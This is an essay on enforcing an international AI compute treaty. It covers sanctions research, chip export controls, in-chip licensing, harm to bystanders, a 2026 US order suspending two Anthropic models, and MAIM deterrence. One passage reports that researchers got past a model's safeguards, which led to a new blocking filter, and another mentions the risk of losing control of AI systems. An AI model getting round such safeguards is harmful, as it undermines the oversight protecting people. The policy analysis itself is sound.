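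The embargo did achieve one of its aims. It kept Iraq from importing weapons technology and deprived the government of the oil money it needed to rebuild its forces. After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. A defender of comprehensive measures could fairly argue that a ban on weapons parts alone would have left Saddam with billions of dollars to spend on smuggling.

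That defence is weaker for AI chips, because a forbidden cluster is cheap for a state. The hidden cluster in the example costs a little over $300 million, less than 3 per cent of Iraq's gross domestic product in 1996, when the country was close to its poorest. A government left with even that much money under an embargo could still buy 10,000 chips if someone was willing to sell them.

### Breadth, cost and endurance

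Supporters of comprehensive measures also point out that such measures are harder to evade. A customs officer can enforce a total ban without knowing which trading company is a front for which laboratory, while narrow measures depend on that kind of knowledge. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues noted in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) that before the attacks of September 2001, the United States had frozen only $301,146 belonging to listed terrorist groups. When the Security Council banned sales of luxury goods to North Korea in 2006, it let each country decide what counted as a luxury.

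Broad measures usually do more economic damage too. The economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier compared 160 countries between 1976 and 2012. They estimated that UN sanctions reduced annual growth by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and comprehensive embargoes by more than 5. Many of the sanctioned countries were also fighting wars, so some of the estimated losses may have had other causes.

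Targeted measures spare more civilians, and partly for that reason they are easier to sustain. The coalition behind the comprehensive embargo on Iraq was unusually large at the start, but Hufbauer and colleagues judged that by 1999 it had "major tears". How long a measure can be sustained matters a great deal in the hidden-cluster case, because stopping exports has almost no effect in the first week but a large effect over several years.

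Hardly anyone can make leading AI chips, so a ban on chips, chip-making tools and cloud services could deny a violator most of what it needs for larger runs while leaving the rest of its economy alone. A government that loses access to foreign steel or wheat can normally find another seller, so the states imposing the ban have to cover more goods and recruit more countries to do comparable harm. For a breach of a compute cap, a ban limited to chips, tools and cloud services therefore looks like a better first choice than an embargo, so long as the few countries in the supply chain all take part.

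### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from Hufbauer and colleagues, who studied 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets or aims, so the count has 204 entries. They scored each entry from 1 to 4 for how far the imposing side got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A score of 9 is a modest achievement, meaning that the imposing side partly reached its goal and sanctions helped somewhat. By this standard, 70 of the 204 entries (34 per cent) were successes.

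The success rate depended heavily on the demand. Sanctions succeeded in 51 per cent of the entries where the aim was a modest change, such as the release of a political prisoner, compared with 30 per cent for major changes of policy and 31 per cent for attempts to weaken a country's military potential. Admitting inspectors to one site might be a modest change for the hiding state, unlike abandoning a programme that its leaders consider vital to national security.

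Broader measures did better in the raw figures. Combined restrictions on finance, exports and imports succeeded in 25 of 62 entries (40 per cent), and trade restrictions without financial ones in 10 of 40 (25 per cent). This is weak evidence because there are so few entries. If breadth made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in nine. Financial measures used alone, mostly cuts in aid, succeeded in 36 per cent of entries, which suggests that the kind of measure matters as well as its breadth. Governments also tend to save the broadest measures for the worst disputes, so the choice of breadth isn't random.

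The political scientist Robert Pape thought the successes were mostly illusory. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes, out of 115 cases, reported in an earlier edition of the study. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met these criteria, a success rate of about 4 per cent across the 115 cases. He attributed the outcome in 18 of the others to force, including foreign-backed coups. He found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and judged three impossible to decide.

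One of the 18 was Rhodesia, where white minority rule ended in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions. Pape credited a guerrilla war that the government could no longer contain. His general point about force is strong, but his method could only lower the total, because he rechecked the claimed successes and not the claimed failures. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed the recount, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

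Much of the disagreement arises because Hufbauer and colleagues gave sanctions credit for helping alongside military pressure, while Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve a political aim by themselves. A government that treats sanctions as one step before sabotage or force, as in the MIRI draft, can reasonably use Hufbauer's higher figure, but one that hopes sanctions will spare it from ever using force should give more weight to Pape's lower figure.

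Newer data have not raised the estimate. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, is several times larger, and a later edition covers 1,325 sanctions between 1950 and 2022. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) put the success rate from the 2020 paper at about 30 per cent. This may be too high, since the database relies heavily on governments' own statements about the results of their policies. Felbermayr and colleagues also found that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Over the same period governments moved from trade bans towards financial and travel measures. These narrower sanctions may work less well, but the fall could also reflect a change in aims, because governments made more demands about democracy and human rights, which are hard for an authoritarian government to grant.

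The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, assessed the UN's targeted sanctions separately by purpose. The figures above combine these purposes. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, the consortium's database covers all of the UN's targeted sanctions between 1991 and 2014 and divides 23 country programmes into 63 episodes. The researchers judged whether each episode coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained the target by cutting off resources, or signalled that the target had broken an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk reported in *How and when do sanctions work?* that coercion worked 10 per cent of the time, and constraint and signalling 27 per cent each.

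This is a reason to design measures for a compute agreement that work even if the violator never gives in, such as an export stop that keeps a cluster from growing. The percentages may not carry over, because many of the UN's targets were armed groups or governments fighting civil wars. A state that depends on imported chips has more to lose. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctions succeeded almost half the time when trade between the two sides had exceeded 10 per cent of the target's economy, compared with a third overall.

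All these counts also have a selection problem, because governments don't need to impose sanctions when the threat alone succeeds. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes and 40 targets give way at once. The governments impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those concede. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 per cent, although the policy worked in 55 of the 100 disputes. The targets that remain after the threat are the most stubborn, so imposed sanctions succeed less often than threats and sanctions taken together.

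Failed threats can also go uncounted if governments quietly drop them, which would bias the results the other way. Hufbauer and colleagues included some cases that ended with a threat, but a private warning that worked may leave no public record. Biersteker and van Bergeijk concluded that threats are generally more effective than the sanctions that follow them. If they are right, much of the value of a penalty clause in an AI treaty would lie in the breaches it prevented, which a count of imposed sanctions would not include.

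### What chip controls have done to China

The American controls on chip sales to China are the closest real test of a sector measure aimed at compute, although they do not punish a broken agreement. In Pape's terms, they are a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to delay improvements in its military capabilities. They can show whether withholding chips slows AI development. But because the United States has not promised to lift them in return for any specific act, they provide little evidence about whether withholding chips would bring a government back to a treaty.

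The controls have also changed repeatedly, which makes their effects hard to measure. In October 2022 the Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links to other chips but calculated as fast as an H100 at the precision used for most training. The department blocked the H800 a year later. Nvidia then sold the much weaker H20. The government stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share. The H200 was still the most powerful chip allowed in November 2026, when the department tightened the rules again.

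There is reasonable evidence that the controls have limited how much compute Chinese companies have. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The following month, Lin Junyang, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

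These statements are more convincing than American claims of success because the companies had little to gain by admitting weakness, but they don't show what would have happened without the controls. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Some of that gap would probably exist without the controls, because American companies spend much more.

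The controls did not keep Chinese developers from training strong models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months and released it in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on several tests. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many chips as the hidden cluster has, and V3 took about three times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. A control that leaves a country with tens of thousands of good chips can make the largest runs difficult, but it cannot keep developers there under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

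Smuggling loosens the limit further. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to fill the hidden cluster. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case against a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

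China's response to export controls could also weaken future penalties. During 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, partly to create demand for domestic ones. Huawei's chips remain scarcer and less capable, but the longer the controls last, the more reason Chinese firms have to improve them. If Chinese chips become good enough, halting American chip exports to enforce a treaty will no longer hurt China much.

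A treaty could make narrower export controls possible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that American restrictions cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If suppliers could check how buyers used exported chips, they could sell to most customers in a country and refuse only those who broke the rules. Suppliers would then also have more trade to withhold after a breach.

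### Licences inside the chip

The narrowest penalty would work through the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed several such mechanisms, including caps on the number of operations, remote or automatic shutdown of large clusters, and offline licensing.

Under offline licensing, each chip would have a unique identity and a protected counter. An authority would issue each chip a digitally signed licence, valid for a fixed time or number of operations. The chip would verify the signature, deduct its use from the allowance, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. The owner could load a new licence without connecting the chip to the internet. The authority would penalise an owner by not renewing the licence.

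This has a large advantage over an export stop because it affects chips the violator already owns, and could even affect chips that nobody had found. If the hiding state left 10,000 chips off its register, it would have to either request licences for them, which would reveal that they existed, or let them stop working.

A monthly licence would usually expire long after the breach, because the hidden cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 70 hours. To stop the cluster at the ceiling, the authority would have to limit each chip to 10²⁰ operations per licence, or a little under three days of work. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the same total in about seven hours. Licences that short would inconvenience honest users, and any failure at the licensing authority would soon disrupt every data centre.

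Al Ramiah and colleagues also listed the fixed set, a mechanism that might allow longer licences. The hardware would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, preset group of others. A group of 16 chips, the size that the MIRI draft exempts, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips ran at the same speed as the hidden cluster's, or two under the draft's more optimistic assumptions. The state would then have to train one model across hundreds of poorly connected groups, which is possible in principle but slow and difficult.

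All this depends on chips built for the purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues accepted that not all mechanisms requiring hardware changes are ready for use. Many current chips already have some useful parts, such as secure boot, which checks that a chip starts with approved software. But Baker and colleagues warned that methods built into chips still face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and that insecure chips may need replacing. Scher and colleagues observed that an owner whose chips are in an unknown location could decline to install new firmware, the software that controls the hardware. New chips will eventually outnumber the old ones, but the old ones will still matter if 10,000 of them are enough for a forbidden run. Devices attached to the outside of existing chips might partly solve this problem, though inspectors would first have to find the chips.

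Someone must also hold the keys that sign the licences. Baker and colleagues recommended requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through verification technology, so that no single government could abuse it. Suppose five governments hold keys and any two can renew a licence. Chips would stop only if four governments refused to renew, which protects against abuse but also lets a violator that holds a key keep its chips running with the help of one ally. If renewal required all five signatures, any one government could shut down the others' data centres by refusing to sign.

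Buyers already worry that a foreign rival could disable their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed tracking technology for exported chips. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A country with this worry has good reason to buy other chips, even slower ones. Licensing would therefore have to apply to every major chipmaker, including Huawei, or the governments most likely to break the agreement would choose hardware that no one else could turn off.

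## Harm to third parties

A third party is anyone harmed by a penalty who neither committed the breach nor imposed the penalty. For example, if the operating licences in a hidden cluster's chips lapsed, the forbidden run would stop, but so would the work of any hospital or university renting time on those chips.

Broad sanctions reduce a government's revenue and the country's foreign earnings, so clinics have less money and importers buy less food and medicine. Trading partners lose customers, and chipmakers lose sales. After the US government stopped exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. Researchers can also lose access to their tools. The code-sharing site GitHub restricted accounts in Iran in 2019 to comply with American sanctions and did not get a licence to restore full service there until January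 2021.

### Deaths and lost income

Governments often sanction countries that are already at war or in economic collapse, where death rates might rise anyway. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot tried to separate the effect of sanctions from that of war or collapse. The study covers 152 countries between 1971 and 2021 and sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the United Nations.

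The researchers first gave more weight to the unsanctioned cases that most resembled the sanctioned ones. They then checked the timing and found no significant difference in death rates before sanctions began, but a rise afterward. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment, because the US and EU are more likely to sanction countries that vote differently from them, and a country's votes should not directly affect its citizens' health.

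Sanctions raised deaths among children under five by about 9 per cent, and among people aged 60 to 80 by a little over 2 per cent. Infant mortality was about 6 per cent higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and more than 10 per cent higher from the seventh year. In a country with 500,000 births a year, where 20 in every 1,000 children die before the age of five, a 9 per cent rise would mean about 900 more deaths a year.

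Rodríguez and colleagues estimated that unilateral sanctions, which the US or EU imposed without the UN, caused about 564,000 deaths a year worldwide between 2012 and 2021 (statistical margin 368,000 to 761,000). This total deserves less confidence than the percentages, because it applies average effects to every sanctioned country. These deaths would be 3.6 per cent of all deaths in those countries, which implies almost 16 million deaths a year there, over a quarter of the world's. That number is hard to reach without China, which has been under American and European arms embargoes since 1989. If the total includes China, it probably attributes many deaths to measures that had little to do with health.

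The study found no statistically significant effect from UN sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues suggested that the UN's decisions get more public scrutiny, and that American sanctions do more damage because so much trade uses the dollar. They also warned that their data could not rule out substantial harm from UN sanctions. Indeed, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier estimated in *Sanctioned to Death?* (2021) that an average episode of UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 years for American sanctions.

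Neuenkirch and Neumeier found a similar pattern in their earlier study of growth. They estimated that UN sanctions reduced growth for ten years and left income per head about 25 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with about 13 per cent over seven years for American sanctions. A council enforcing a compute treaty therefore shouldn't assume that collective approval would make a broad embargo safe.

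There are other reasons to be careful with the mortality study. Its funder, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, is a think tank that has long criticised American sanctions, and Rodríguez directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela. Death statistics from sanctioned countries can also be unreliable. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Iraq's government had manipulated the survey behind the best-known claims about child deaths under the embargo. But the mortality study's results held up under several methods, and in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to the journal that published it, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) called the evidence compelling.

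A ban on AI chips resembles an arms embargo more than a ban on oil exports, because it takes little from a government's revenue or a country's food supply. Arms embargoes had a significant effect on deaths in only two of the seven age groups, and other sanctions explained more of the deaths in tests that included both. The estimates are therefore a strong argument against responding to a hidden cluster with a general embargo, but a weak one against stopping chip exports.

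Cutting aid would be a particularly bad substitute. Stanford researchers found that aid sanctions on poor countries lasting five years or more can cancel 64 per cent of progress against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, and 26 per cent of progress against deaths among children under five (Stanford, 2025). A government can lawfully end voluntary aid in response to a breach, but doing so would put mothers and infants at risk without removing any of the violator's chips.

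### Medicines in Iran

American law has long allowed companies to sell most medicines and medical devices to Iran. But a sale also needs a bank, an insurer and a shipping company, and any of them can refuse a lawful deal for fear of punishment under sanctions, which is called over-compliance.

Refusing to finance even humanitarian trade with a sanctioned country can be a rational choice for a bank. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Suppose a bank would earn $5,000 by financing a shipment of medicine, and its lawyers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the bank turns the business down.

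American sanctions on Iran harmed people with epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that makes the skin blister and tear at the slightest friction. Many Iranian patients relied on foam dressings from the Swedish company Mölnlycke, which stopped supplying them after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In a March 2019 letter to an Iranian patients' charity, quoted that year in Human Rights Watch's *"Maximum Pressure"*, the company said it had suspended all business with Iran, even business that American exemptions allowed.

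Iran's government was also to blame for medicine shortages. In December 2012 it dismissed its health minister, Marzieh Vahid Dastjerdi, after she complained that the central bank had not provided the foreign currency for medicine imports. Sanctions had made that currency scarce, so the government's role is hard to separate from the effect of sanctions.

A chip ban could produce the same kind of refusal. A distributor that faces a large fine for supplying a forbidden cluster might stop selling the country ordinary servers, or hospital scanners that contain graphics chips. A numerical limit would help, because it is much easier for a seller to check whether an order exceeds 16 H100-equivalents than whether it might "support" a prohibited project.

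### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two AI models, which affected people well beyond those it had named. This is the best recent example of how a sudden cut-off affects an AI company's customers, although the restriction was not a penalty for breaking an agreement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign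 employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost a service that the order still allowed them to use. This was close to over-compliance, though it resulted mainly from the lack of an identity check rather than from excessive caution. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

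Allied governments were no better protected. European governments, companies and research institutes in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos without notice, as did NATO, according to The Next Web (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the order also affected a programme in South Korea, whose members reportedly included Samsung and the state internet security agency.

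Many of these organisations were using the models to find and repair security flaws. About 100 security professionals, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders (reported in Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). If they were right, the order also harmed people who had never used either model, because flaws in software they relied on went unrepaired for longer. Nobody appears to have measured how much difference the 19 days made, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

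The government imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a group of trusted American users, about 100 organisations (Berker, 2026, *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and government researchers had tested it. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so ordinary users were still slightly worse off after the order ended.

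Some people saw the order as punishment. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) traced that view to an earlier dispute in which Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models. But the official reason for the order was national security, and no one had accused the company of breaking a compute or safety agreement.

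### Exemptions, notice and compensation

Security Council Resolution 2664 of December 2022 created the broadest humanitarian exemption in UN sanctions. It lets UN agencies and many aid groups make payments and supply goods for humanitarian work or basic human needs without violating UN asset freezes. Aid groups no longer need permission for each transaction under these freezes. The United States soon added similar permissions to many of its own sanctions.

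But the resolution covers asset freezes, not bans on trade in particular goods, and most commercial sellers fall outside it. An exemption also cannot make a bank or manufacturer do business. Switzerland and the United States tried to solve this problem for Iran in 2020 with a payment channel in which the US Treasury gave banks written assurances. The first deal covered about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant medicines, but few companies used the channel afterwards, partly because they had to disclose so much about each sale.

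Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state the right to consult the Security Council about a solution if the Council's measures against another country cause it special economic problems. Twenty-one states invoked it over the embargo on Iraq. The Council appealed to other governments and international lenders to help them, but it had no fund to pay them from. A right to consult would help the customers of a data centre even less, because they would have to persuade their own governments to raise the matter.

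A wind-down period gives people time to finish contracts or find another supplier. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian company Rusal, which made about 6 per cent of the world's aluminium, and gave its customers until early June to stop dealing with it. The price of aluminium rose by about 30 per cent within two weeks. The Treasury extended the deadline repeatedly and lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main owner, Oleg Deripaska, gave up control. The extensions spared factories in Europe and elsewhere, but they also let Rusal keep trading.

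Third parties have rarely received compensation for harm from sanctions. The UN Compensation Commission paid about $52 billion to people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, mostly out of Iraqi oil revenue, but it excluded losses that resulted solely from the embargo. European courts can award damages to a company that the EU has wrongly put on a sanctions list, and one Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, won €50,000 for harm to its reputation. No court has offered anything comparable to ordinary customers of a correctly listed firm. Sajadi and colleagues raised the question of liability for sanctions' effects on health, though it would be hard to prove in court that a particular sanction caused a particular death.

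### One data centre, two groups of customers

Suppose the hiding state put its 10,000 H100-equivalents in a commercial data centre alongside 40,000 others that a cloud company rents to ordinary customers. One customer is a hospital network that stores medical scans there and uses AI to help read them. On the second day of the forbidden run, inspectors arrive who have the power to close all or part of the site.

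| Order | Effect on the forbidden run | Effect on ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power to the whole site | Stops at once | They lose every service, including access to stored scans |
| Close the site after 30 days | Finishes, and the state could repeat it about four times | They have time to move |
| Switch off the 10,000 chips | Stops, but could restart on the other 40,000 | None unless the run restarts |
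| Switch off the 10,000 chips and cut the fast links between the rest | Stops, and would be very hard to restart | They can use finished models but not train large ones |

If power to a data center were cut to stop a forbidden training run, a hospital that stores its data there would lose access before it could move elsewhere. Copying 500 terabytes of scans over a 10-gigabit line takes at least four and a half days, which is most of the time the run needs. Thirty days' notice would give the hospital ample time to move, but it would also let the run finish.

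Switching off only the 10,000 chips would leave the cloud company able to move the run to its customers' hardware, where 40,000 chips would complete the whole run in about 35 hours at the same speed per chip. The last order in the table therefore also cuts the fast links. If inspectors split the remaining chips into groups of no more than 16, the size the MIRI draft exempts, the hospital could keep reading scans, because most finished models run on a few chips. A university training its own large model would have to stop, even if its project were innocent.

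The inspectors would need to stay and watch the traffic between groups. They could measure its volume without reading its contents, which would protect patients' records. If the cloud company refused, the inspectors would have a much better case for cutting the power, ideally after the hospital had moved its urgent work elsewhere.

The exemption should cover a hospital's computing work, not the whole data center that runs it. If a treaty protected any site with a hospital among its customers, governments could shield a forbidden training run by hosting a hospital's work at the same site. Each hospital should also have to keep a backup at a second site, as many already do in case of fire or flood.

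Compensation would be affordable. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, refunding all the ordinary customers for a month would cost about $58 million. The treaty could require operators to deposit that money before they open a large site. The deposit would be about $1,150 for each of the 50,000 chips, or less than 4 per cent of the 2025 price of an H100. It would cover the rent but not the harm from a cancelled operation or a delayed cancer diagnosis, so refunds should be paid automatically from the deposit and larger claims left to a tribunal.

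### Whether harm to bystanders makes a penalty wrong

Some critics think no success can justify sanctions that kill people who had no part in the breach. The philosopher Joy Gordon, in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), compared broad sanctions to a siege, which hurts civilians first and the leadership last. Rodríguez and colleagues argued that, from a rights-based view, evidence of lost lives is reason enough to suspend sanctions. Someone who judges policies by their consequences would also ask whether the sanctions achieved anything.

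The objection is strongest when a sanction works by harming third parties. A general embargo meant to make citizens desperate enough to turn on their government cannot work unless they suffer. Closing the shared data centre is different, because it would stop the run even if the centre had no other customers. Many ethical traditions treat harm as easier to justify when it is a foreseen side effect than when it is the means to an end. But carelessness would still be wrong, for example if inspectors cut off a hospital when they could have disconnected only the forbidden chips.

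Defenders of penalties reply that leaving a breach unpunished also harms third parties, only different ones. If a forbidden model helped someone build a biological weapon, the people the weapon killed would be as innocent as the hospital's patients, and there would be far more of them. Other governments might also conclude that the limits no longer bind anyone and start their own training runs.

The reply is sound but can justify far too much. If a year of the embargo, which kills about 900 children annually, reduced by just 1 in 8 million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, it would save about 1,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and a government could cite one to defend almost any cruelty, even as a penalty for a minor breach such as filing a register late.

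The hidden run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can already download. The model would probably add little risk, so most of the harm from leaving the breach unpunished would come from other governments becoming less willing to keep the limit. Denying the violator more chips would address that problem directly. A general embargo would have to add enough deterrence to outweigh the deaths it caused. Its supporters have not shown that it would, and sanctions of all kinds succeed in only about a third of cases.

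## Sabotage and military force

A ban on chip sales would limit the hiding state's next training run, but the current one would still finish in just under six days. Unless the state's chips need licences that can lapse, probably only sabotage, seizure of the hardware or an attack on the data centre would stop the current run in time. These measures physically prevent a breach from succeeding, while a penalty makes the violator worse off for committing it. Strategists similarly distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the punishment would outweigh the benefits of success.

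An attack could prevent a violation or punish it, depending on when it came. Bombing the hidden cluster on the second day would stop the run. By the seventh day the state would have its model and could have sent a copy elsewhere. Weights the size of DeepSeek-V3's take up about 700 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in about ten minutes. Destroying the chips would then prevent later runs, but would only punish the state for the finished one. International law forbids armed reprisals, in which one state uses force to punish another, so the case for attacking data centres has to rest on prevention.

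### What Article XII allows

In a 2023 article for *Time*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his view that its signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty would let a party take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is building or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. These actions range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

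These conditions are looser than they sound, because the draft does not define credible evidence and a party can act without the Executive Council's approval. Article II presumes a forbidden aim, so even a laboratory that exceeded the ceiling by accident could meet the first condition. The emergency exception would also cover almost any run as short as the hidden cluster's. Scher and colleagues hope that the dispute procedure, which requires a reply within five days, is quick enough for other parties to wait for a ruling. But they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

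The acting state must publish a statement when the action starts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, and promise to stop once stated conditions are met. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Occupation, annexation and regime change are prohibited. Parties need only minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the laws of war, which prohibit attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with their military advantage.

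The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, as with inspections. A slightly different version, *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties, which would at least make a blocked finding embarrassing.

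Article XII applies to states that never joined and, under Article XV, to states that have left. Parties also agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. Most arms-control treaties do not make such threats explicit. Scher and colleagues do, because they think a clear threat deters better and because a written rule can also limit misuse.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

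Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments will threaten sabotage whether or not a treaty authorises it. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

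Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, start from the fear that a state could gain a decisive lead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so produce better AI systems. A state with such a lead might develop weapons that undermined its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the AI systems it built, which would endanger its allies too. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use the lead peacefully, because nothing could force it to keep that promise once it was ahead.

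The next premise is that rivals can disrupt the project. Leading models need data centres so large and hot that hiding them underground is difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax security at most AI companies and a fragile chip supply chain, and they think fixing these weaknesses would take so long that a developer would lose its lead.

They conclude from these two premises that a state expecting sabotage will either avoid the most threatening kinds of development or negotiate. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, only governments that know they can sabotage one another. More stable forms would add inspections and agreed limits. MAIM is therefore partly a prediction about what states will do and partly advice on how to make that behaviour safer.

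In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated how likely the prediction is to come true, using the example of an American lead over China. He put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it carried out such attacks, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes in these estimates, and would be 51 per cent if each were 80 per cent, but under 13 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

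### Unclear limits

A threat works poorly if the other side cannot tell what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the limit, but MIRI objected that this comes very late, perhaps too late to respond. Progress towards it is also gradual, so a developer could hand over slightly more research to AI each month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. Even the company training a model often cannot predict what it will be able to do.

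Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a threat can deter without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. Governments can also clarify their limits through talks, or by starting with minor sabotage as a warning. Delaney made a similar point about Russia, which would probably send aircraft into NATO airspace more often if it knew nobody would shoot them down.

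These examples support vague limits on discrete events, such as a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border. They give weaker support for vague limits on a research programme that changes a little every week. A compute treaty could largely remove this problem, because both sides can know a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. MIRI recommended moving the limit back to something easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Its own draft treaty does roughly this, which helps explain how MIRI can reject MAIM and still include force. However, a strike under such a limit could stop a training run that posed no danger.

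### Hidden projects and short delays

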